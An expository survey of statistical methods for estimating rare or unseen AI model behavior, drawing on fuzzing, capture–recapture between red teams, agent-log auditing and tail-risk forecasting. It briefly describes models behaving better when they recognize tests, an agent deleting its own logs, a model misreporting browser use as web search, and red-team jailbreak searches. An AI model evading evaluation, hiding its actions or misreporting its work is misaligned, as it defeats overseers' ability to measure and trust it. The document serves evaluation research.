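A safety evaluator usually has only the finished model and many transcripts, and wants to know how likely the next transcript is to show something that none of the others did. Software testers have the same problem with programs, but they can check an estimate by running the test longer.

### Program behaviors as species

A fuzzer feeds a program millions of randomly generated inputs and checks for crashes. A week without a crash does not prove that the program has no bugs, and testers had no good way to measure how much evidence it provided. Böhme (2018), in *STADS* (short for "software testing and analysis as discovery of species"), treated each input as a draw and the path it takes through the program's code as its kind. The Good–Turing estimate, f1/n, then estimates the chance that the next input takes a new path. Böhme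 argues that if nothing has crashed so far, a crash would itself be a new kind of behavior, so f1/n is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes a bug.

The bound is weaker than it looks, because a bug may affect only a few of the inputs that take a familiar path. If it affects one input in n, a campaign of n inputs misses it 37% of the time, and missing it doesn't change the count of singleton paths. The bound holds on average over many campaigns, but testers mostly want it for campaigns that found no bugs. An evaluator who groups a model's answers by topic has the same problem, because a rare harmful answer to a familiar question adds no new topic.

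One of Böhme's examples is a week-long campaign against libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. The fuzzer was AFL, which was widely used at the time. The last column of the table is the Chao1 estimate.

| Time | Inputs | Paths found | Singletons | Doubletons | Chance that the next input is new | Estimated total paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | 7 in a million | 6,371 |
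| 24 hours | 124.8 million | about 5,100 | 95 | 42 | 0.8 in a million | about 5,200 |
| 7 days | 973 million | 5,392 | | | | 5,408 |

After 12 hours, the fuzzing campaign had apparently missed 22% of the paths, but only seven inputs in a million would have taken one of them. The estimated total number of paths was too high at 12 hours. At 24 hours it was too low, and the fuzzer later found more paths than that. The first two terms of the Good–Toulmin sum predict about 365 new paths for the second 12 hours, but the fuzzer found about 150. The fuzzer, AFL, changes how it samples in response to what it finds, which probably explains part of the error.

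Böhme also ran a modified AFL on six open-source programs, ten times each for 100 hours. Values of f1/n from runs on the same program were within a factor of ten of one another, while values for different programs differed by factors of a thousand or more. Böhme takes this as evidence that one campaign is representative of others, but ten runs with the same bias would also agree. For libxml2, which reads XML files, the richness estimate based on average figures after 48 hours is about 9,900 paths in total, but the fuzzer had found 10,846 after 800 hours.

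Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, compared estimates with what further testing found, using a fuzzer that does not learn from earlier inputs. Their kinds were small blocks of code, and a single input can run thousands of them. In one illustration, the hundredth input enters a long unexplored branch and raises the number of singletons from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. Lee and Böhme therefore count the inputs that run at least one singleton, which gives an estimate of 3 in 100. They took this method from Ma and Chao, who developed it with Chinese poetry in mind, where certain characters tend to appear in the same line.

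The next table shows single campaigns against two programs. The last column counts the additional runs that reached new code when the campaign continued to twice as many inputs, so an accurate estimate should match that count.

| Program | Time | Singletons | Runs with a singleton | Runs that then reached new code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freetype2 | 10 minutes | 207 | 55 | 52 |
| Freetype2 | 6 hours | 254 | 51 | 47 |
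| Freetype2 | 24 hours | 425 | 59 | 58 |
| Libpng | 10 minutes | 31 | 26 | 21 |
| Libpng | 6 hours | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Libpng | 24 hours | 6 | 6 | 3 |

For Freetype2, counting runs gave a nearly exact estimate, while counting singletons gave one up to seven times too high. Both methods become noisy with fewer than ten singletons, as the Libpng figures show. Across eight programs, the median error from counting runs was a fifth of that from counting singletons. But even counting runs greatly overestimated the chance of finding a bug, because most new code is harmless. On four programs with known bugs, its average error was 39 to 348 times the true risk.

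The same count works for transcripts of AI agents, which often show several behaviors each. For KnowSum's lists of theorems, Q1/m gave the expected number of new names in the next response. The fraction of transcripts that contain at least one singleton estimates the chance that the next transcript will contain anything new.

### The share of users who will meet a new defect

In *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) apply f1/n to reports from beta testers. Each report is a draw from the population of users, and each distinct defect is a kind. They interpret the ratio as an upper bound on the share of users who will encounter a defect that testing missed. The same ratio from a fuzzing campaign doesn't measure how many customers will encounter defects, because a fuzzer's inputs reflect how a machine generates random files.

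They tested it on a simulated program with 20 equally common defects.

| Reports | Average estimate | Average true share | Samples in which the estimate was at least as high as the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 89% |

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call the estimate an upper bound in the sense that it is slightly too high on average at every sample size. But a developer has only one sample, and with 50 reports the estimate fell below the true value in 43% of samples. An upper limit that holds reliably for a single sample needs a margin for sampling error. Fifty reports are too few to give a useful limit, because by Skorski's bound the typical error at that size can be as large as 11 percentage points.

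The simulation also assumes that every draw is an encounter with a defect, so the ratio estimates the share of further encounters that will involve a new defect. The share of users who will meet a new defect can be lower or higher. Suppose 1,000 users send in 100 reports, no user sends more than one, and eight defects are reported only once. About 8% of further reports will then concern new defects, but only about 0.8% of users will meet one. If instead every user meets ten defects and 8% of these encounters are with new ones, more than half of all users could meet a new defect. The estimated share of users is the number who met a defect that nobody else met, divided by the total number of users, including those who had no trouble.

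Public bug trackers are unsuitable for estimating what testing has missed, because people seldom report a defect that somebody else has already reported, so nearly every defect looks like a singleton. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas recommend crash data that the software records automatically. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a random sample of conversations rather than a set of complaints.

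Some defects hide others. For example, a user whose program crashes at sign-in never reaches the later screens. The bound covers hidden defects while the software stays the same, because users can't reach them without first hitting the defect that hides them. It no longer applies once developers fix a common defect. If the sign-in crash stopped 30% of users, fixing it sends all of them into parts of the program that the testers may hardly have seen. Retraining a model to remove failures found in testing can have the same effect.

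### Kinds seen too few times to judge

One example of a behavior is rarely enough to tell whether a system handles it well. So Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose measuring the total probability of every kind of behavior that appears fewer than τ times in the data. When τ = 1, this is the missing mass. Higher values of τ also include kinds that appear in the sample only a few times.

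The measure shows how much of a system's performance rests on weak evidence. If a system is right 99% of the time on well-supported kinds, which make up 74% of use, and the other 26% has little support, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 73% to 99%. Testing the common kinds more heavily would barely narrow this range.

Pal and colleagues calculated their published figures by taking each kind's share of the sample as its probability. This gives unseen kinds no weight, so the result at τ = 1 would always be zero. The shuffling argument behind the Good–Turing estimate suggests instead using the share of answers whose kind appears at most τ times. This is because the last answer's kind appears fewer than τ times among the other answers exactly when it appears at most τ times in the full sample. For the 100 answers in the running example, this gives 8% instead of zero at τ = 1, and 16%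 instead of 8% at τ = 2. At τ = 5 both methods give 26%, because no kind appears exactly five times.

Pal and colleagues found a blind-spot mass of about 95% at τ = 5 in motion data from wearable sensors, and about the same in the main diagnoses from 275 hospital admissions. The agreement may reflect how finely they divided the data, rather than the generality of the method, as they suggest. In a public set of 1,533 wearable recordings, they started with 14 activities as the kinds, then split them by sensor angle and intensity of movement into 44 and 78 kinds, and the blind-spot mass rose each time. The 95% comes from a still finer division. An evaluator could get almost any figure by changing how finely the data is divided, so a blind-spot mass means little without the rule used to divide the data into kinds.

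### A coverage figure belongs to one source of prompts

Böhme's estimates apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. If it never makes files above a certain size, a bug that needs a larger file has no effect on f1/n, however long the campaign runs. Ecologists have the same limitation when small fish slip through their nets.

For a language model, the source of prompts can matter more than the size of the sample. Suppose a model recommends a dangerous dose of medicine in one of every 50 conversations about a sick child. An evaluator who generates prompts from random topics reaches this subject once in 10,000 conversations, while real users raise it once in 200. A red team, whose job is to provoke failures, suspects the problem and asks only about sick children.

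| Source of conversations | Rate of the failure | Chance of seeing it in 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Random topics | 1 in 500,000 | 2% |
| Logged user traffic | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| Red team on this subject | 1 in 50 | almost 100% |

An accurate estimate of missing mass from any one of these samples would not apply to the other two. Random topics take little effort to generate and are easy to reproduce, but they don't match anyone's actual use. Logged traffic is the best basis for estimates about users, although past users may differ from future ones, and a few determined attackers will hardly appear in a random sample of it. The red team's sample is the most useful for finding this failure, but it is the least reliable of the three for estimating how often users will encounter it.

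If two sources differ only in their mix of known prompt types, the evaluator can correct for the difference by weighting the singletons. Suppose a sample has 500 coding prompts with 20 singletons and 500 medical prompts with five. The unweighted estimate is 2.5%. If real traffic is 10% coding and 90% medical, each coding singleton should count as 0.2 and each medical one as 1.8, so the weighted estimate is 13 in 1,000, or 1.3%. Weighting cannot correct for prompt types that are missing from the sample.

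### How adaptive search breaks the estimate

Most red teams search adaptively, using each result to choose the next prompt. This changes the counts of rare kinds even if the model stays the same, so the estimated coverage can reflect the team's search habits rather than how much it has missed. Suppose a red team finds eight failures once each, then tries three variations of each successful prompt to confirm them. If the variations all work, each failure has now appeared four times, f1 is zero, and the estimated coverage is 100%, although the team has explored nothing new. A team that looks for something different after every failure will see each failure only once, and its estimated coverage will be zero.

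Adaptive search also improves as it runs. AFL keeps every input that reaches new code and modifies it further, so one lucky input can give it access to a whole region of the program. For example, many file formats begin with a fixed sequence of bytes, and a fuzzer that has not yet produced that sequence reaches almost none of the code that processes the rest of the file. Ten minutes into a campaign against libjpeg-turbo, AFL had run 70.5% of the program's statements. Böhme's formula predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, could cause a similar jump in a red team's findings.

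Böhme expected this bias to fade as discoveries slowed, but *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later found that estimators designed for non-adaptive testing substantially underestimate the risk in adaptive campaigns. A tester who trusted them might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. Estimators that try to correct for adaptive testing are still inaccurate. In Lee and Böhme's tests on eight programs, one existing estimator for adaptive fuzzing was at least 100 times too low on every program, and their own was between two and 700 times too high.

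Researchers have looked for other ways to make these estimates reliable. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* uses the data from an adaptive campaign to simulate many non-adaptive ones and extrapolates from those. This reduced the bias at least tenfold on four programs. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test, on artificial programs whose true total is known, whether richness estimates become reliable once doubletons are as numerous as singletons. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points to the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which ecologists use when they search more intensively around each find. It divides each observation by the chance that the survey would include it. An automated red team might be able to record these chances, but a human one can hardly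 know them.

The simplest solution is to use adaptive search for finding failures and a separate random sample for estimating coverage.

Even a random sample of tests can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 1,000 real conversations, but behaves well in the nine out of ten tests it recognizes. Its rate of harmful behavior in testing is then one in 10,000. In 3,000 tests, an evaluator has a 26% chance of seeing the behavior, compared with 95% if the model never recognized tests. The estimated missing mass could be accurate for conversations that look like tests, but the evaluator could not tell from the test transcripts that the model behaves differently in real conversations.

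### The overlap between two testers

Capture–recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two searches. Biologists use it to count animals by marking those they catch and checking how many in a second catch are marked. Software inspectors have used it since the early 1990s to estimate how many defects remain in a design or program. It needs only two lists of distinct failures, not how often each one came up, so a tester can repeat a prompt any number of times without affecting the result.

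Suppose one tester finds 40 failures in a model, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second tester found 12 of the first tester's 40, or 30%. If the second tester's 30 failures are also 30% of all failures, the total is about 100 (40 × 30/12). Together the testers found 58 different failures, so about 42 are missing from both lists.

For small counts, *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a version by Chapman, which adds one to each number and subtracts one from the result. Here it gives 41 × 31/13 − 1, or about 97. The usual standard error is about 16, so the 95% range is roughly 65 to 130 even if every assumption holds. Matching errors can distort the estimate more. If the testers describe three of the 12 shared failures so differently that nobody notices the match, the simple estimate rises from 100 to 133. Wildlife biologists have the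 same problem with genetic samples, where a laboratory error creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again.

The most serious assumption is independence, which means a failure on one tester's list is no more or less likely than any other failure to be on the second tester's list. Testers who read the same jailbreaking guides will find the same failures. If they shared 20 failures instead of 12, the estimate would be only 60. Testers who divide the topics between them will have too little overlap, and with four shared failures the estimate would be 300.

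Testers who never communicate can still produce dependent lists, because some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose a model has 50 easy failures and 50 hard ones. The first tester finds 35 easy and 5 hard, and the second finds 25 easy and 5 hard. On average, both will find the same 18 failures, 17.5 easy and 0.5 hard. The estimate is then 40 × 30/18, or about 67 failures, when there are actually 100. This bias disappears if one of the two testers is equally likely to find every failure, but testers can rarely arrange that.

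An evaluator cannot tell from the lists alone how dependent they are, and so should report a range. In the first example, 28 failures are only on the first list, 18 are only on the second and 12 are on both. If the lists are independent, the estimated number of failures on neither is 28 × 18/12 = 42. Otherwise, the estimate is 42 times the odds ratio between the lists, which is above 1 if failures on one list tend to be on the other too. An odds ratio of 2 would mean 84 missing failures and a total of 142.

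*Beyond Automation* (2026) provides real numbers for such a calculation. It compared two groups of 20 people who searched for security weaknesses, one with access to language models and one without. The first group reported 104 distinct findings and the second 62, with 46 in common, so together they had 120. The simple formula gives a total of 140, which suggests that all 40 people missed 20. That is probably an underestimate, because easy weaknesses inflate the overlap.

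### Agent actions that no log recorded

An evaluator of AI agents may also have incomplete records of what an agent did. Telemetry, the records software sends out about its own activity, can lose entries when a relay fails, and the remaining log doesn't show that anything is missing. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture–recapture to estimate how many actions were missing, with actions in place of failures and logs in place of testers.

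In the main experiment, from November 2026, Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions and shut down two telemetry relays together for 15 to 45 seconds. Each run had 316 to 353 actions and three logs. Two logs came from telemetry, one on the agent's side and one on the receiving side. The third recorded the end state, meaning the changes and outgoing messages that remained after the run. It misses any action that a later one overwrote or undid. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions were in none of the logs. The method multiplies the number of actions found only in the end state by the number found only in telemetry, then divides by the number found in both, as with 28, 18 and 12.

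The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, and the median error was about four actions. Theodoro planned 300 runs and excluded 23 for technical faults, mostly delays on the laptop that ran the experiment. If all 23 count as misses, the success rate falls from 97% to 90%. The estimate worked because the two sources were nearly independent. The end state showed 59.6% of the actions that both telemetry logs had lost and 60.4% of the rest. When the estimate used just the two telemetry logs, the interval contained the true count in ten of the 277 runs, because the same outage had removed the same actions from both.

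Theodoro lists six conditions for relying on such a count. The results on matching, batches, uneven loss and blocks come from earlier experiments with simulated loss.

| Condition | Share of 95% intervals that contained the true count when it failed |
|---|---|
| No trusted counter numbers every action (if one does, the auditor should read it instead) | does not apply |
| Auditors can match records of the same action exactly | 89% in one setting, 40% in another |
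| At least two logs list every action separately, whatever route it takes, and no log loses a whole batch at once | 76% with unlisted actions, 34–61% with lost batches |
| One log is of a different kind from the others | 4% |
| Actions that the other logs lose together are as visible in that log as the rest | 19% |
| The interval allows for losses in blocks | 56% |

In the test that produced the 19% figure, Theodoro made the telemetry logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the end state could not show, but the intervals hardly widened. The estimate looks just as precise when the conditions fail, so an auditor has to check them in the design of the system. The favorable result comes from one experimental set-up with replayed sessions and no agent trying to hide anything. An agent that deliberately removed its own records would probably break the fifth condition.

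### A procedure for reporting missed behavior

An evaluator could combine these methods as follows.

1. **Define the source.** Record the model version, system prompt, tools, sampling settings and origin of the conversations. For a statement about users, draw users at random from recent traffic and take one conversation from each. For agents, check first that the logs are complete, or estimate what they lack.

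2. **Define the kinds before reading.** Write down what makes two behaviors the same. Treat refusals and ordinary answers as kinds too, so that every conversation counts toward n. Have two people sort some of the same transcripts independently, to catch false singletons.

3. **Read a first random sample.** Count the conversations that contain at least one behavior found in no other conversation, and divide by the size of the sample. This estimates the chance that the next conversation will show something new.

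4. **Check the estimate on a second random sample.** Count how many of its conversations show a behavior that the first sample lacks. Given the first sample, each new conversation has the same chance of doing so, and the ordinary margin of error for a proportion applies. If ten of 1,000 new conversations show something new, the estimate is 1%, and the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true figure is below 1.7%. The general bound that Kalai and colleagues state for ten singletons in a single sample of 1,000 rules out only values above about 17%. Adding the second sample to the first can only reduce the missing mass, so the 1.7% limit also holds for the two together.

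5. **Report thin support.** Choose how many examples are enough to judge a behavior, and give the share of conversations whose behaviors appear no more often than that.

6. **Keep the red team's results separate.** If possible, have two teams work without contact and compare their lists. Give the number of distinct failures, the overlap, and the estimated total for several odds ratios. Leave these conversations out of steps 3 to 5.

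7. **Compare tests with real use.** If common behaviors have clearly different rates in test conversations and in logged traffic, the test results don't describe deployment. Similar rates are reassuring only about common behaviors, since a model could still hide a rare one.

8. **Say when the figures expire.** Draw a new sample after any change to the model, its instructions, its tools or its users.

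The main result might then read: "The next conversation drawn at random from March traffic has about a 1% chance of showing a kind of behavior we have not seen, and we are 95% confident that the chance is below 1.7%." At a million conversations a month, that limit means up to 17,000 could show behavior missing from the sample. The limit assumes that the sampled conversations are independent, that the readers recognize a new behavior when they see one, that April's users resemble March's, and that the model does not act differently when it detects an evaluator.

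## Forecasting named rare behaviors from small evaluations

An evaluator can use a random sample of conversations to estimate the chance that the next one will show any new behavior. Often, though, the evaluator has one particular failure in mind and has not seen it in any test. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that people use these models so heavily that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent after release. At a billion answers a day, a one-in-a-million behavior appears about a thousand times a day.

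### What zero occurrences allow

If each answer shows the behavior with probability p, independently of the others, then n answers contain none of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability equals 5%, since any larger p would make a sample without the behavior even less likely. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0, and for small p the left side is almost exactly −n·p, so the limit is about 3/n. If the behavior never appears in 1,000 answers, we can rule out rates above 0.3% with 95% confidence, and with 10,000 answers the limit falls to 0.03%.

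An evaluator needs about three million answers with no occurrences to claim that a behavior's rate is below one in a million. If the behavior appears once, the evaluator needs about 4.7 million. A model with a true rate of one in two million meets the standard but will fail the test 78% of the time, because the behavior will appear at least once in three million answers. These figures assume that the evaluator recognizes the behavior every time. If an automated judge misses half of the cases, the upper limit on the rate after n answers with no detected occurrences doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

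Developers can collect samples large enough to measure moderately rare behaviors. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next answer. They counted 20 named types of misbehavior in these answers and used the rates to forecast the new model's behavior after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across several GPT-5 releases, and that the method cannot measure behaviors rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

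The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Over all 20 types of behavior, the forecasts were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but they were closer for eight of the 11 types whose rates changed by at least half.

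### How close each query comes to failure

Counting failures discards information, because queries that produce only refusals in testing can still differ in how likely they are to produce something worse. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the behavior. One query might have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand and another of one in a billion, although both look safe after ten samples. If the behavior is a fixed piece of text, the evaluator can calculate this probability exactly, without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to the successive tokens.

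Much of the risk in deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues therefore try to predict the highest one among n future queries from a much smaller test set drawn from the same distribution. They first convert each elicitation probability p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p but has no upper limit.

Extreme value theory describes the highest of many independent draws. Under fairly general conditions, its distribution approaches one of three families, whatever the distribution of the individual draws. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, which covers exponential, normal and many other tails. A Gumbel variable with location μ and scale β exceeds ψ with probability 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)). For large ψ this is close to e^(−(ψ − μ)/β), and its logarithm is a straight line in ψ. The upper tail of the individual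 scores then follows a similar line. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ,

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line by least squares to the ten highest scores among 100 to 1,000 test queries. To forecast the highest score among n queries, they set S to 1/n, which gives ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore adds the same amount to the highest score, which is equivalent to dividing −log p by a constant. Suppose the line fitted to 1,000 test queries gives a highest elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ for 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ for 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a factor of 1.5, and the forecast assumes that it will shrink by the same factor with each further tenfold increase.

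| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |

The forecast is sensitive to the slope. If the line had given 10⁻⁵ for 1,000 queries instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about one in 3,000, or fifty times lower. The theory also doesn't guarantee that these scores belong to the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues support the choice partly by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, so the main evidence for the method is how well it predicts.

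### Forecasts for up to 90,000 queries

For the main test, a language model wrote many queries seeking dangerous chemical or biological information on 19 topics. Jones and colleagues measured the probability that two Claude models, 3.5 Sonnet and 3 Haiku, and their base versions would produce one fixed harmful sentence per topic. They forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For comparison, they fitted a normal curve to all the test scores, which amounts to assuming that −log p is log-normal.

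| Measure | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The line's forecasts were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. If that figure and the mean error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is often useful but occasionally very wrong, and its forecasts have no uncertainty ranges to help an evaluator tell which ones are reliable.

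Averaged over deployment sizes, the line's error fell from 2.0 to 1.3 as the number of test queries rose from 100 to 1,000, while the log-normal fit's error stayed between 2.3 and 2.4. The log-normal fit depends mostly on ordinary queries, and more of them provide little information about the extreme ones.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries produces the target sentence when the model answers each query once. This chance can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce the sentence. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing it, the chance that at least one does is 63%. With 1,000 test queries, the mean error of these forecasts was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal fit.

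A fixed sentence is only a proxy, because a model can convey the same information in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per query and checked them for a key term. The forecasts' mean error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for taking the highest probability in the test set. When the worst query's probability was below 50% in testing but above 50% in deployment, the forecast predicted the change three times out of four. However, these probabilities were much larger than those of the fixed sentences, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale, and the deployments had at most 10,000 queries.

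The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than their test sets. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would require extending the line to a deployment a million times larger than the test set, and checking that forecast would take about a billion queries.

### When the test set lacks a kind of query

Later results on other models are less favorable. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the same method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

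The forecast error has several sources. Random variation in the top scores usually makes the forecast somewhat too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues found more overestimates than underestimates. Curvature in the tail can make the forecast too high or too low. If deployment includes a rare kind of query that the test set lacks, the forecast will tend to be too low, because the fitted line describes only the kinds in the test set.

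Suppose that one query in 10,000 uses a jailbreak that always works. A test set of 1,000 queries will contain no such query 90% of the time, while a deployment of 100,000 queries will contain about ten. The line in the earlier example would forecast that the worst query in deployment has a one in 60 chance of producing the behavior, but the true chance would be 100%.

An evaluator could get warning of this problem by applying a species estimator to the queries instead of the answers. If five of the 1,000 test queries are singletons, the Good–Turing estimate is that about 500 of the 100,000 deployment queries will be of kinds that did not appear in the test, so the line has no information about them. The estimate would not show whether any of those queries were dangerous, but the evaluator would know not to rely on the line alone.

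Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecaster. They fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model to make forecasts of its behavior more accurate, using a game in which it must keep a password secret. This reduced the squared error of the forecasts on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. They caution that a model trained on a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, so evaluators should also check it with measures not used in training.

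### Sampling from a less safe copy

Forecasts of this kind need an elicitation probability for each test query, and sampling is expensive when that probability is small. Importance sampling makes it cheaper by drawing answers from a different model that misbehaves more often, then correcting for the difference. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use an altered copy of the model under test. If p(x) is the original model's probability of answer x and q(x) is the copy's, the estimate from k answers is

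(1/k) · Σ h(x)·p(x)/q(x)

where h(x) is 1 if a judge considers the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. An answer that the copy gives 5,000 times as often as the original counts for only 1/5,000. The estimate is correct on average as long as the copy can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to a request once in 10,000 times and the copy does so half the time. In 500 attempts, ordinary sampling has only a 5% chance of finding a harmful answer, while the copy will produce about 250 of them. If each has a weight of 1/5,000, the estimate is (250 × 1/5,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. In this ideal case, the standard error is less than 5% of the estimate. Real weights vary, and a few answers with large weights can dominate the sum.

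The estimate can also be too low without any sign of error. If the original model has two equally likely kinds of harmful answer and the copy almost never produces one of them, most sets of 500 answers will give an estimate of about half the true value. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by blending the copy with the original and choosing the blend that best matches the original's harmful answers.

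Angell and colleagues tested the method on five open models with 313 harmful requests and no jailbreaks. The method used 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling and generally produced matching estimates. They report that 500 answers are enough for probabilities near one in 10,000. The evidence is weakest at that level because the reference sample had only 10,000 answers per request. At that rate, such a sample contains one harmful answer on average and none 37% of the time. They also left out requests for which the reference sample contained no harmful answers. Some of their estimates go down to about five in a trillion, which no feasible sample could check.

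Importance sampling requires more access than most outside evaluators have. Angell and colleagues need the model's weights to make the copy, and they need the probability of every sampled answer under both models. They also need a very accurate judge. In the example above, an ordinary refusal is twice as likely under the original as under the copy, so its weight in the estimate is two. If the judge mistakes one refusal among the 500 answers for a harmful answer, the estimate rises by 2/500, which is forty times the true probability.

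An accurate estimate of the probability of a harmful answer to one request may be far off for a slightly different request. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective, this probability often changed by orders of magnitude. In one case, it rose from about one in eight million to 28% for the worst rewording. An evaluator therefore needs estimates for many requests, and could use those estimates in place of the fixed sentences in Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

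*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, so it doesn't need the altered copy. The method periodically shifts effort toward partial answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event, and adjusts the weights to keep the probabilities right. Liu and colleagues found it more efficient than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks.

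### Newer models behind an API

Evaluators who can only send prompts and read responses have another option if the behavior comes in degrees. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often random prompts make a model write or reason for at least 20,000 tokens. They began with 1,000 prompts and kept the tenth that produced the longest responses. They then made small random changes to those prompts, keeping a change only if the response stayed above the length cutoff for that top tenth, and again kept the tenth with the longest responses.

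For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, a tenth of the prompts produced at least 878 tokens. A tenth of those reached 1,719, a tenth of that group reached 8,118, and about a third of the remaining prompts reached 20,000. Multiplying the shares gives the estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 prompts, and ordinary sampling with the same number would have found only about one such response. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort, the estimated probability was 1.3%.

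In four tests on open models, the method's average estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling, but Eshra and colleagues make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities. The method also depends on intermediate steps, which response length provides. For a behavior that either happens or doesn't, it would need some measure of how close each response came to showing the behavior.

The figures do not describe ordinary use, because the prompts were strings of 40 tokens drawn at random from a small language model's vocabulary. For some of the open models, using a different small model changed the estimate by a factor of up to 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore recommend the method for comparing models on the same prompts, not for predicting how often users will encounter the behavior.

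### Named and unnamed behavior

All these methods need a named behavior, because someone has to write the target sentence, instruct the judge or define the scale. Species estimators need only a rule for telling kinds apart, and they estimate the total probability of all kinds missing from the sample. They also assume less about the rare cases, so they cannot extrapolate as far. A smoothed Good–Toulmin sum is reliable only up to about log n times the sample size n, while Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of up to 900 by assuming a shape for the tail.

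Suppose an evaluator reads 100,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds 100 kinds of behavior that appear once, none of them harmful. The estimated missing mass is 0.1%, so about 1,000 of the next million conversations will show something new. The table gives four models that fit this result. In each, unseen kinds have a total probability of 0.1%, but the probability of a harmful kind among them differs.

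| Probability of the harmful kind | Chance that 100,000 conversations show none | Harmful conversations in the next million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | 10 |
| 3 in 100,000 | 5% | 30 |

The Good–Turing estimate is nearly the same in every row, so it cannot show whether the new behavior consists only of unusual but harmless requests or includes 30 serious failures.

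The 3/n limit narrows the range if the evaluator would have recognized the harmful behavior. The behavior's absence from 100,000 conversations then puts its probability below three in 100,000, or 3% of the missing mass. The name given to the behavior can be broad, such as "any answer that could help someone cause mass casualties", as long as readers can apply it reliably.

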